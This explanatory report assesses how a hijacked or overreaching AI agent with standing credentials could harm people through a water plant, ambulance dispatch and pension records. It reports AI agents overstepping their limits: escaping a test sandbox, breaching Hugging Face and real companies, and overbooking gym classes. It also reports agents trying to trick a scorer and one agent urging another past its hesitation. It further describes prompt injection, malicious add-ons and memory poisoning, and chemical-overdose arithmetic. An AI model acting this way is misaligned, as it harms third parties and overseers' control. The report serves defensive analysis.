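# How a compromised AI agent could harm people through water treatment, emergency dispatch and pension records

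## AI agents, their credentials and the systems they can reach

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps. To act on other systems it needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that identify it to those systems. An agent is compromised when an outsider steers it or steals its credentials, and the outsider can then use everything those credentials open. An agent can also do damage without an attacker by overreaching, which means using its access in ways its operator did not authorise. In both cases, the possible harm depends on what the credentials give access to.

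Suppose a mid-sized city runs one agent for its administrative work. The water department has given it an account on the treatment plant's supervisory software so it can adjust the chlorine target when the river water changes. The ambulance service lets it write to the dispatch system to correct addresses and mark crews as available. The pension fund lets it edit members' records, including their bank details. All three accounts stay active even when the agent has no task. One morning the agent reads a document that an outsider has planted, and from then on it acts for that outsider.

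This city is hypothetical, but some parts of the scenario have happened. Intruders have logged in to water controllers. In *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, Mehta describes how hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into one near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, at a station that regulated water pressure for two rural townships. The hackers had searched the internet for a particular model of controller and tried the factory password. Their search turned up at least 11 American targets, including a brewery and an aquatics centre. Mehta's account of the break-in involves no AI agent.

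Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, wrote with five partner agencies that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Their guidance, published in New Zealand on 1 May 2026 as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The hypothetical part of the scenario is that the imaginary city has ignored this advice and given one agent write access to all three services.

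### How an agent acts

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses travel to illustrate how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot asked for a travel plan writes one, while an agent buys the tickets and books the hotel. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an agent works. The agent takes in instructions, fetches any further material they call for, processes it, may take an action, and returns a response. Along the way, it can go back to the language model several times, each time with new data or new tools.

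In the city, the cycle might begin with a maintenance ticket about the river turning muddy. The agent's software passes the ticket to the language model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a short piece of text naming a tool that reads the latest chlorine values. The software runs the tool and returns the values to the model, which then names the tool for changing the chlorine target and supplies a number. The model has no connection of its own to the plant, so the software sends the request with the credential attached. The plant's system checks the credential, but this check doesn't cover the reason for the number.

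A hijacker exploits that gap, for instance through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction.

Developers used to need a custom integration for each system an agent called. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which agents call databases, tools and other services. Kong and colleagues report that hundreds of enterprises have announced support for it. A common format makes it easier to connect an agent to another department's system, which makes it more plausible that one agent would hold credentials for three departments.

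### Standing credentials and logins for one task

A standing credential stays valid between tasks, so whoever controls its holder can use it at any time. NIST's post *Back to the Future* explains that developers use long-lived keys because they are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Such a key doesn't verify who is using it, so anyone with a copy can call the service, usually with broad rights. Copies are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

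A login can instead be limited to one task. When a dispatcher asks the agent to correct an address, a separate server could issue a token that expires after a few minutes, works only with the dispatch system and permits only that edit. A thief who found the token after it expired could not use it. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, can support such tokens, and Booth and colleagues note that MCP already relies on OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. The short expiry gives much less protection against an outsider who is steering the agent while the token is still valid.

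Valid credentials also make misuse hard to see. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the audit log as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

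### From the office network to the pump

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop. In a water plant, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with the set-point (the target value) and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* calls this closed-loop control, because the output affects the next input. In open-loop control, established settings determine the output, and in manual mode people do everything. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes and do not require AI.

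SCADA is the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers. It collects and displays readings from scattered sites and sends out new set-points, the target values for the controllers. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, while local controllers run the process. An agent with a SCADA account therefore doesn't need to drive a pump directly. It can change a set-point, and the controller then moves the process towards the wrong value.

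Engineers usually describe the separation between plant and office with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and networks in levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre used the model to sort current and potential uses of AI in operational technology (OT). The table combines the uses the two agencies list with examples from a water utility.

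| Purdue level | In a water utility | Typical or potential use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, valve | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Store of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
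| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, work orders | AI agents and language models for business processes |

On this account, language models belong at the top of the stack, where they typically work on data that the plant has exported. The city's agent is also at the top, but it has a credential that gives it access from the business network down to level 2. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant.

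Real utility networks are less orderly than the model. A town may need to monitor an unstaffed pumping station miles away, and a contractor may want to diagnose a fault without driving there. Mehta says utilities therefore connect parts of the control network through ordinary municipal networks or remote-access software, sometimes with poor separation. An agent on the municipal network may face fewer barriers to reaching the pumps than the diagram shows.

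The dispatch and pension systems have no such stack beneath them. Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) is the software that records emergency calls, ranks them and assigns crews, and a pension database is an ordinary business system. Neither has a controller with its own sensor that can check whether a street address or an account number is correct, so only software checks on the data, office procedures or a person who notices can catch a false entry.

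### Advice, approval and control

The agent's influence on a plant also depends on a person's role between its output and the controller. An agent that only advises reads the data and reports, for example, that the chlorine target looks low; the operator decides what to do and makes any change. With approved commands, the agent prepares the change and a person releases it. In closed-loop control by the agent, the agent repeatedly reads the values, picks a new target and writes it to the controller without a person approving the change. The PLC's own loop keeps running beneath the agent's slower one. Engineers have long nested control loops this way, but with conventional algorithms running the slower loop.

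CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend putting an advisory system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they advise owners to limit such control where no human is in the loop. They write that language models in particular "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, since a model can produce a plausible but false answer.

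Approval, the middle option, is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The NIST post compares it with a login attack in which intruders send a user so many confirmation requests that the user eventually taps "yes". An agent that asks for permission all day also trains people to approve by reflex. An operator who has approved forty reasonable chlorine adjustments will probably not study the forty-first for long. Limiting the agent to advice can fail too, if the operator comes to follow it without checking the instruments.

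All of these labels describe intended behaviour, but the credential determines what the agent can do, so the account's permissions matter more than the label when assessing potential harm. An "advisory" agent whose account also has write access could make changes if somebody else steered it or if it overstepped its role on its own.

### Three ways to lose a service

Security specialists classify damage to information systems by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality fails when someone reads data without authorization, as when an intruder copies pensioners' names and bank details while every payment still goes out on time. Integrity fails when someone alters data or commands without authorization, as when an intruder changes the chlorine target and the plant keeps running. Availability fails when people who need a system can't use it, as when the dispatch software stops responding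 during a busy night. These examples are hypothetical, one from each of the city's services.

NIST lists data confidentiality and integrity among the primary concerns for a typical IT system. For operational technology (OT), such as plant control systems, it puts safety and fault tolerance first and rejects any security measure that impairs safety. An agent with write access threatens integrity most, because its accounts are meant for changing values and records. Staff notice an outage within minutes, but they may not notice a wrong number in the right field.

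### The chain from login to harm

For the agent's login to hurt anyone, five things have to happen in order.

1. **Valid access.** The target system accepts the agent's credential.
2. **Accepted command.** The system carries out a request made with that credential. An account may permit reading only, or the system may reject a value outside its limits.
3. **Change that matters to the service.** The command alters something on which the service depends. In a plant this means a process-linked write, a change, accepted by a controller, to a value that the running physical process uses. A new set-point for a pump on standby does not qualify until the pump starts.
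4. **Sustained abnormal state.** The wrong condition lasts long enough to matter. An alarm, an operator or an interlock (an automatic rule that blocks or stops an action when a stated condition holds) may end it first.
5. **Harm to people.** Someone drinks the water, waits too long for the ambulance or goes without the money. Even a lasting fault may reach nobody, for instance if the plant holds the water back.

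Counting break-ins gives a poor estimate of harm because each step toward harm requires something the previous step does not supply. An attacker with a password may still not know which values the process is using, and one who successfully changes a value may not know how soon the night shift will look at the trend line. The Aliquippa intruders had access and put a political message on a screen, but Mehta reports no contaminated water and no injuries.

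In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given that":

P(harm) = P(access) × P(command | access) × P(change | command) × P(lasting | change) × P(harm | lasting)

If each of the four steps after access succeeded half the time, one valid login in sixteen would end in harm. The one-half figure is invented to show how quickly the overall probability shrinks over a chain of uncertain steps. The formula does not justify multiplying averages from four different studies, because the same cause can raise several factors at once. For example, an attacker who understands the plant is more likely to choose a value that matters and that operators will overlook.

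The weak points also differ by service. In a pension database, an accepted edit to a bank account already matters, but it hurts nobody until the next payment date, which leaves time to find it. In emergency dispatch, a "sustained" fault may mean one that lasts a few minutes. A water plant has more physical steps between an accepted command and harm, but it serves many more people.

Attackers who control SCADA can also cause harm just by making operators distrust the readings on their screens. Mehta points out that this alone would be deeply disruptive, even if every machine kept working. Operators who cannot tell whether the chlorine reading is real may have to shut down a healthy plant, which would cut off the town's water.

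## How an agent with valid credentials can be turned or go astray

The city's agent already has the first thing needed to do harm, a login that the water, dispatch and pension systems accept. Hostile text, stolen keys, corrupted software or the agent's own overreach can each lead to misuse of that login. The work required of an attacker differs greatly between these cases, but the entries in the plant's or pension fund's logs would look much the same.

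### Hostile text and the confused deputy

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't have to choose a specific victim. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on its tests of the model, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. An attacker who sends that email to a thousand inboxes can hijack every agent that summarises it.

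The trick works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. Developers mark which is which and train models to respect the difference. That training makes a model less likely to follow instructions found in the material, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't, whereas a read-only database account refuses every write.

In the hypothetical city, the attacker might only need to attach a letter to a pension enquiry. The agent opens the letter as part of its job. If the injection works, the pension database receives a well-formed request from a familiar account for the kind of edit that account makes every day. The request does not include the letter, so a clerk who checks the log later will find only the agent's name beside the change.

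Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with certain authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. The outsider in the example has no pension login and could not have made the edit directly. The database correctly verifies that the agent may edit records, but nothing in the exchange shows who the agent is acting for.

An attacker may not need to hide the request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents with email, chat, file storage and command-line access. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory, schedules and messaging channels, and each had an owner. One researcher who was not the owner asked an agent named Ash to keep a made-up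 password secret, and later pressed it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole mail account and asked for confirmation. The researcher had no right to authorize the reset, but Ash accepted their confirmation, carried it out and lost access to its mail.

Shapira and colleagues made this easier than it should be by giving the agents unrestricted command-line access and letting strangers talk to them, against OpenClaw's security recommendations. They aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. A city could configure its agent more tightly, but the agent would still have to take in text from strangers, because its job is to process residents' letters, callers' addresses and contractors' tickets.

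### How often injected text succeeds

AI laboratories now publish figures for prompt injection, but these mean little without the setting and the number of attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark of attacks from a red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system with its owner's consent. With one attempt, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%.

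Anthropic also ran tests in which the attacker improves with practice. It used an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan to test coding and operating a computer through its screen, and attacks supplied by professional red-teamers to test web browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting, with the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded in brackets.

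| Setting | Attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Operating a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The improvement from one model to the next is large. In the browser tests, the added safeguards were one filter on what the agent reads and another on what it tries to do. With both running, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded.

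These averages obscure large differences between scenarios, however. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 succeeded. No attack succeeded in the other 13 scenarios. Results for an older model, Opus 4.6, were also uneven. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attack through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt while others fell quickly. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

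So a city can't estimate its own risk from a published average. The risk depends on whether its combination of tools and documents is closer to a scenario where agents resisted the attack or one where they were compromised. None of these tests put an agent in charge of a water plant, a dispatch desk or pension records.

Model rankings are just as unstable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks using instructions hidden in material the agent processes succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra variant and 2.94% against Luna. The order is reversed on the competition benchmark in Anthropic's card, where Luna was the weakest of the three, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. The choice of attacks may explain much of that difference. OpenAI's rate for Sol was only about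 0.05% for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's rules, but the municipal scenario depends on hidden instructions.

Anthropic points out that its practising attacker has advantages most real ones lack, because outsiders rarely know the target's set-up and repeated failures raise the chance that someone notices. But sending another email takes little effort, and a city that does not review what its filters catch lets an attacker try as often as they like. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed against an email assistant running Opus 4.6. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, since 6,000 failures do not guarantee that the next attempt will fail. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt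 injection may never be fully solved.

### Stolen keys and corrupted components

An attacker who has copied the agent's access token can log in without using the model, so better resistance to prompt injection doesn't help. The attacker sends the token to a service that accepts it, and the service treats the login as the agent's. An unfamiliar network address or an unusual login time might reveal the theft, but only if someone has set up the system to check for them.

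MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026. Security researchers found or demonstrated all four, so the cases show what was possible but not how often criminals did it. In the case dated 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. Through these panels, the researcher could access configuration files containing credentials for the owners' connected applications, and could type requests into the chat window to have the agent run its tools.

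The next case involved a "skill", an add-on that developers share through a public registry. Researchers uploaded one with a hidden malicious prompt that caused code to run on the computer of anyone who used it. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Once an operator installs such a skill, its requests come from the agent's own machine and carry the agent's own credential, so the receiving system has less evidence of misuse than it would with a stolen key. MITRE notes that OpenClaw skills run with the agent's full privileges, so even an add-on for formatting dates could do anything the agent can.

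A third researcher showed that one click on a crafted link could let an attacker change the agent's settings, including the setting that makes it ask a person before acting. The approved-command arrangement described earlier has this weakness if the agent's own software requests the approval, because whoever controls that software can switch the request off. Taking over the agent does not remove an approval that the plant's system requires.

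OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own devices. A city would more likely buy a managed product, but some of the faults MITRE lists are design faults that any product could have. One is using a single agent, with the same memory, both to take in untrusted material and to perform high-privilege actions, as the imaginary city does.

### Memory and scheduled tasks

A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so the software running an agent for months writes notes to files and feeds them back to the model later. In the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, these files held long-term memory, daily logs and the agent's own operating instructions. The software gave the model the instruction files on every turn, and the agent could edit all of them.

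A successful injection can therefore outlast the document that carried it. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this in the fourth of MITRE's cases. A malicious web page caused an OpenClaw agent to run a script that planted instructions in the text the model would receive in future sessions. From then on, the attacker could send new orders from a remote server. MITRE traces the wider weakness to how the framework stores memory. It files scraped web pages, the owner's commands and add-on output identically, with no trust level or expiry date, so nothing in the file later distinguishes a planted sentence from a note the owner dictated.

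Scheduled tasks give the agent a chance to act on it. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and the agent can also run jobs at set hours. If the agent has a standing credential, a planted checklist entry could make it access the dispatch system at three in the morning without anyone asking it to. The access would appear in the dispatch log as a routine job. Deleting the original document or changing the agent's password would not stop this, because the agent would keep its notes and the city would give it the new password.

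This worked less smoothly in the laboratory than the design suggests. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless the owner told them to, and that such jobs often failed to run before a software update on 10 February. An attacker could not have counted on the agent to act on its own initiative. HiddenLayer's demonstration did not depend on that initiative, because the attacker's server sent the instructions.

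### Overreach while pursuing a task

In overreach, the agent's goal, its access and the gaps in its instructions all come from its operator. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports a small case from August in which a person asked an AI assistant to book a gym class. The agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list and moved its user up a place.

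Suppose a city's ambulance service tells the agent to keep the number of available crews above a minimum. The agent could satisfy the instruction by marking crews as available while they are still at the hospital. The dispatch software would receive these updates from an account that changes crew statuses all day, so checking the login could not reveal which ones were false.

The largest documented case began inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was running cybersecurity tests on several models, chiefly an internal research model trained for persistence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, called the flag. The tasks came from a set of 898 called ExploitGym, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved.

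The boundary was a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. It was connected to an internal store of software packages, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for that store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used this login during training runs in May to leave one another notes in the store. They did not need to exploit a flaw because they had permission to use the store, though nobody had intended them to use it this way. They later exploited flaws in the store, and by 8 July they had reached the public internet.

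In some of their reasoning, the agents identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a place where they might find answers. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access and shared them with the other agents. Using these credentials and new vulnerabilities, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained more credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alert that exposed its agents' role until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

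*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI found that most of them already had the right flag but had read that the test also checks how an agent obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

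Two details matter for a city. First, an alert on 27 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, flagged agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a known program on a known task, an ExploitGym run, and advised that it did not need to be stopped. Second, in an exchange on the message board, one agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. This was the confused deputy problem between two agents, neither of which could authorise the action.

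OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The assigned task was again to find a hidden flag on another machine. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but internet access was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

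In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

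Anthropic regards this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the prompt had given them false information. That explanation fits the research model better than it fits Opus 4.7. In all four Opus runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but no run stopped for that reason. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the activity, which relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

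All of these were cyber tests in which the developer had asked for a break-in of some kind. OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic kept its models' safety training intact but ran them without the misuse filters and monitoring it uses on public products. Neither the results as a whole nor the figure of six runs in 141,006 shows how often a municipal agent would do the same, since a pension clerk's assistant is not given capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI says that its production software and instructions can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from the company's own testing, and the independent inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

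The circumstances of these incidents apply to a city's agent better than the rates do. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and another in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, shared three conditions: disabled safety classifiers, no real-time monitoring and some path to the internet. A commercial product would normally keep its classifiers on. A city agent that reads email has a path to the internet by design, and real-time monitoring would depend on the city.

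## From a changed set-point to harm through drinking water

Suppose the city's agent, hijacked or mistaken, sends the water plant a new chlorine target and the plant's software accepts it. For the change to harm anyone, a pump has to dose the water to the new target, the treated water has to pass through storage and the mains, and people have to drink it before the staff notice and correct the problem.

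### From the screen to the tap

Water plants add chlorine to kill bacteria and viruses. A plant might keep it as a concentrated liquid, called the stock solution, and use a small metering pump to push the liquid into the main water pipe. The dose is the amount of chlorine added to each litre of water. Some of the chlorine reacts with bacteria, mud and other matter, and the amount left over, called the residual, keeps disinfecting the water in the pipes. If the residual drops while the dose stays the same, something in the water is using up more of the chlorine.

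The set-point can be a target for the dose or for the residual. With a dose target, the controller calculates the pump speed from the water flow. With a residual target, it uses the feedback loop described earlier, with readings from a chlorine analyser downstream of the pump. If someone enters a residual that the pump can't achieve, a controller with no other limits will run the pump at full speed.

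The pump adds the chemical to the water, and the two mix in the pipe or in a basin. The water then stays in a tank while the chlorine works, before flowing through the mains to people's taps. The pump responds to a new set-point within seconds or minutes, but the changed water may take an hour to reach the nearest kitchen and a day or more to reach the far end of town.

### Doses that software already sets

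Some utilities already let software choose chemical doses without a person approving each change. K-water, South Korea's public water company, does this on a large scale. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, sensors measure the water, the SCADA system collects the readings, a model produces new control values, and the system operates the equipment.

*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the plant process by process. To set the chlorine rate, the system reads the temperature and residual chlorine in the basins, then predicts how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate. For the coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink, it sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as heavy rain or excess algae, and applies a model for that type. It repeats its analysis every one to five minutes.

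Shin, who works for K-water, says there are 43 plants. According to notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on the pilot plant at Hwaseong, people have minimal involvement in the dosing rates. The plant has 25 employees, who work in teams of four.

This is closed-loop control by AI, but unlike the imaginary city's system, K-water's models don't process letters, so nobody can hijack them with a sentence hidden in one. They use methods such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees to turn measurements into a number. An outsider could still change the doses through the accounts used to maintain the system or through the companies that supply it. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, lists 16 small and medium-sized contractors on the project, two of which worked on the automatic operation.

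Other "AI water" projects only advise staff. K-water describes its energy management software as suggesting operating plans, and Shin lists a planned decision-support tool based on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. In the Korean city of Gimhae, software looks for leaks and abnormal water quality and alerts a manager, according to Smart City Korea's *Gimhae City implements AI-powered smart water management to achieve a "zero-leakage city"* (2025). A false alert there could waste a crew's time, but it wouldn't change a chemical dose.

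Utilities are moving, at different speeds, from AI that advises staff towards AI that controls treatment. Kang, Kyung and colleagues, in *AI-Based Determination of Target pH for Carbon Dioxide Injection*, developed a model to automate a decision that staff at one plant now make by hand, the choice of a target pH, which is a set-point. Daejeon planned to put automatic coagulant dosing into full operation in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Busan Metropolitan City is still preparing for autonomous operation and aims to finish the work in 2029.

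In the United States, the more immediate issue may be access to data. In *Rough Water Ahead*, Danahy cites a June 2026 advisory about AI suppliers asking utilities for full historical SCADA logs, and an industry survey in which 49% of utilities had no active policy on AI use. Danahy works for a security company, which has an interest in utilities taking the problem seriously. Holding old logs doesn't let a supplier change a dose, but if an intruder later gained write access, the logs would help them understand the plant.

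These projects show that software can set a plant's dose every few minutes as part of normal operation, though none of them, as described, uses a language-model agent to choose the dose.

### How much chemical the pump can add

The dose depends on how strong the stock solution is, how fast the pump runs and how much water flows past:

dose = stock concentration × pump rate ÷ water flow

A hypothetical plant treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour. Its stock solution contains 120 grams of chlorine per litre, and its normal dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L), or 1.5 grams per cubic metre. The plant therefore needs 750 grams of chlorine an hour, and the pump must deliver 750 ÷ 120 = 6.25 litres of stock an hour.

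Now suppose the agent raises the target to 50 mg/L. If the pump can deliver at most 10 litres an hour, it adds at most 1,200 grams of chlorine an hour, and the dose cannot exceed 2.4 mg/L, though the screen may show 50. If the pump can deliver 100 litres an hour, the same command produces 24 mg/L, sixteen times the normal dose. The agent has the same permissions and writes the same number in both cases. The doses differ because of the pump's capacity, which nobody can increase through a login.

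The cap weakens when less water flows, because the pump can then put the same amount of chlorine into a smaller volume.

| Water flow (m³/h) | Feed needed for 1.5 mg/L (L/h) | Highest dose with a 10 L/h pump (mg/L) | Highest dose with a 100 L/h pump (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.25 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 300 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 12 | 120 |

A pump that looks small enough to be safe at midday can therefore be much too large at three in the morning, when less water is flowing. A controller that adjusts the feed to the flow normally prevents this, but a pump in manual mode keeps delivering the same amount. If the water stops and the pump keeps running, concentrated chemical collects in the pipe and moves downstream as a slug when the flow resumes.

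Plants can fit a flow switch that stops the chemical feed when the water stops moving. In February 2019, in an accident that involved no attacker, large amounts of fluoride entered the pipes of some homes in Sandy, Utah, and residents reported pain and stomach trouble after drinking the water. Utah Public Radio's *Utah Report Details How Tainted Water Was Released To Homes* (2020) says that a private firm investigating for the regulators mainly blamed a faulty safety flow switch and a pump that was in manual mode during a computer hardware upgrade.

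The stock tank sets a second physical limit. At the normal rate, the invented plant uses 150 litres of stock a day. If the pump draws from a tank that holds one day's supply, it will empty the tank in 90 minutes at 100 litres an hour. That ends the overdose, but the plant then sends out water with no new chlorine until someone refills the tank.

### How storage delays the change

The treated water now enters a storage tank of 2,000 cubic metres, which holds four hours' flow. Assume that the tank stays full, that incoming water mixes through it at once and that nothing uses up the chlorine. The tank starts at 1.5 mg/L and the incoming water contains 24 mg/L, so after *t* minutes the water leaving the tank contains

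C(t) = 24 − 22.5 × e^(−t/240)

The 22.5 is the difference between the incoming concentration and the original one. The exponential term shrinks that difference as new water replaces old, and 240 is the number of minutes the flow takes to supply one tankful. The outgoing water passes 4 mg/L after about 28 minutes. It reaches 6.5 mg/L after one hour and 21 mg/L after eight hours, about the length of an unmonitored night.

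With the small pump, the incoming water contains 2.4 mg/L, so the tank can never pass 2.4 mg/L, however long the fault lasts.

The tank also slows the recovery. If an operator restores the normal dose after five minutes, the outgoing water peaks at about 2 mg/L. If the operator takes an hour, the outgoing water stays above 4 mg/L for another two and three-quarter hours, because the overdosed water is already in the tank. The operator could shorten that time by closing the outlet or draining the tank, if the city has enough water elsewhere.

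Real tanks don't mix perfectly, and in a long tank with baffles the water may leave roughly in the order it came in. The reading from an analyser at the outlet would then barely change for up to four hours before jumping to nearly the full 24 mg/L. Staff with an analyser near the pump would have most of those four hours to act.

### The legal limit and the time to respond

The 4 mg/L mark comes from the US limit for chlorine in drinking water, which J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024) reproduces from the federal rules. It is a poor alarm threshold for a sudden fault because the limit applies to a yearly average. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a utility averages all its samples for each month, then averages those monthly figures over a year and recalculates the result every quarter. A recent copy of the rule, in J. J. Keller's *Compliance requirements*,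 still uses a running annual average.

Suppose the invented plant's samples average 1.5 mg/L for eleven months and 24 mg/L for the twelfth. The annual average is (11 × 1.5 + 24) ÷ 12, or about 3.4 mg/L, so the plant meets the limit despite a month of extreme overdosing. An overdose of a few hours would barely change the average. Passing 4 mg/L after 28 minutes therefore doesn't by itself break the limit, and it doesn't mean anyone will fall ill at that moment. Because the rule covers exposure over a year, the plant needs separate alarm levels for faults that develop in minutes.

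Whether 28 minutes is long enough depends mostly on where the analyser is. Suppose staff need 15 minutes after the alarm to restore the normal dose. If an analyser next to the pump raises the alarm after two minutes, the outgoing water peaks at about 3 mg/L. If the only analyser is at the tank's outlet and its alarm is set to 4 mg/L, the outgoing water peaks at about 5.2 mg/L and stays above 4 mg/L for another hour and a half after staff correct the dose.

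Fifteen minutes is realistic for someone already in the building. *Emergency Report Form 1* (2016), from the Massachusetts environmental regulator MassDEP, uses an invented accident to show utilities how to fill in the form. An operator arrives at 7:00 to find a pH alarm sounding, discovers a lye pump in manual mode and shuts it off at 7:15. The regulator and the utility don't issue a do-not-drink order until 8:15. By then residents have already called about burns, because the alarm had gone off before anyone arrived and nobody had connected the device that should have telephoned the staff.

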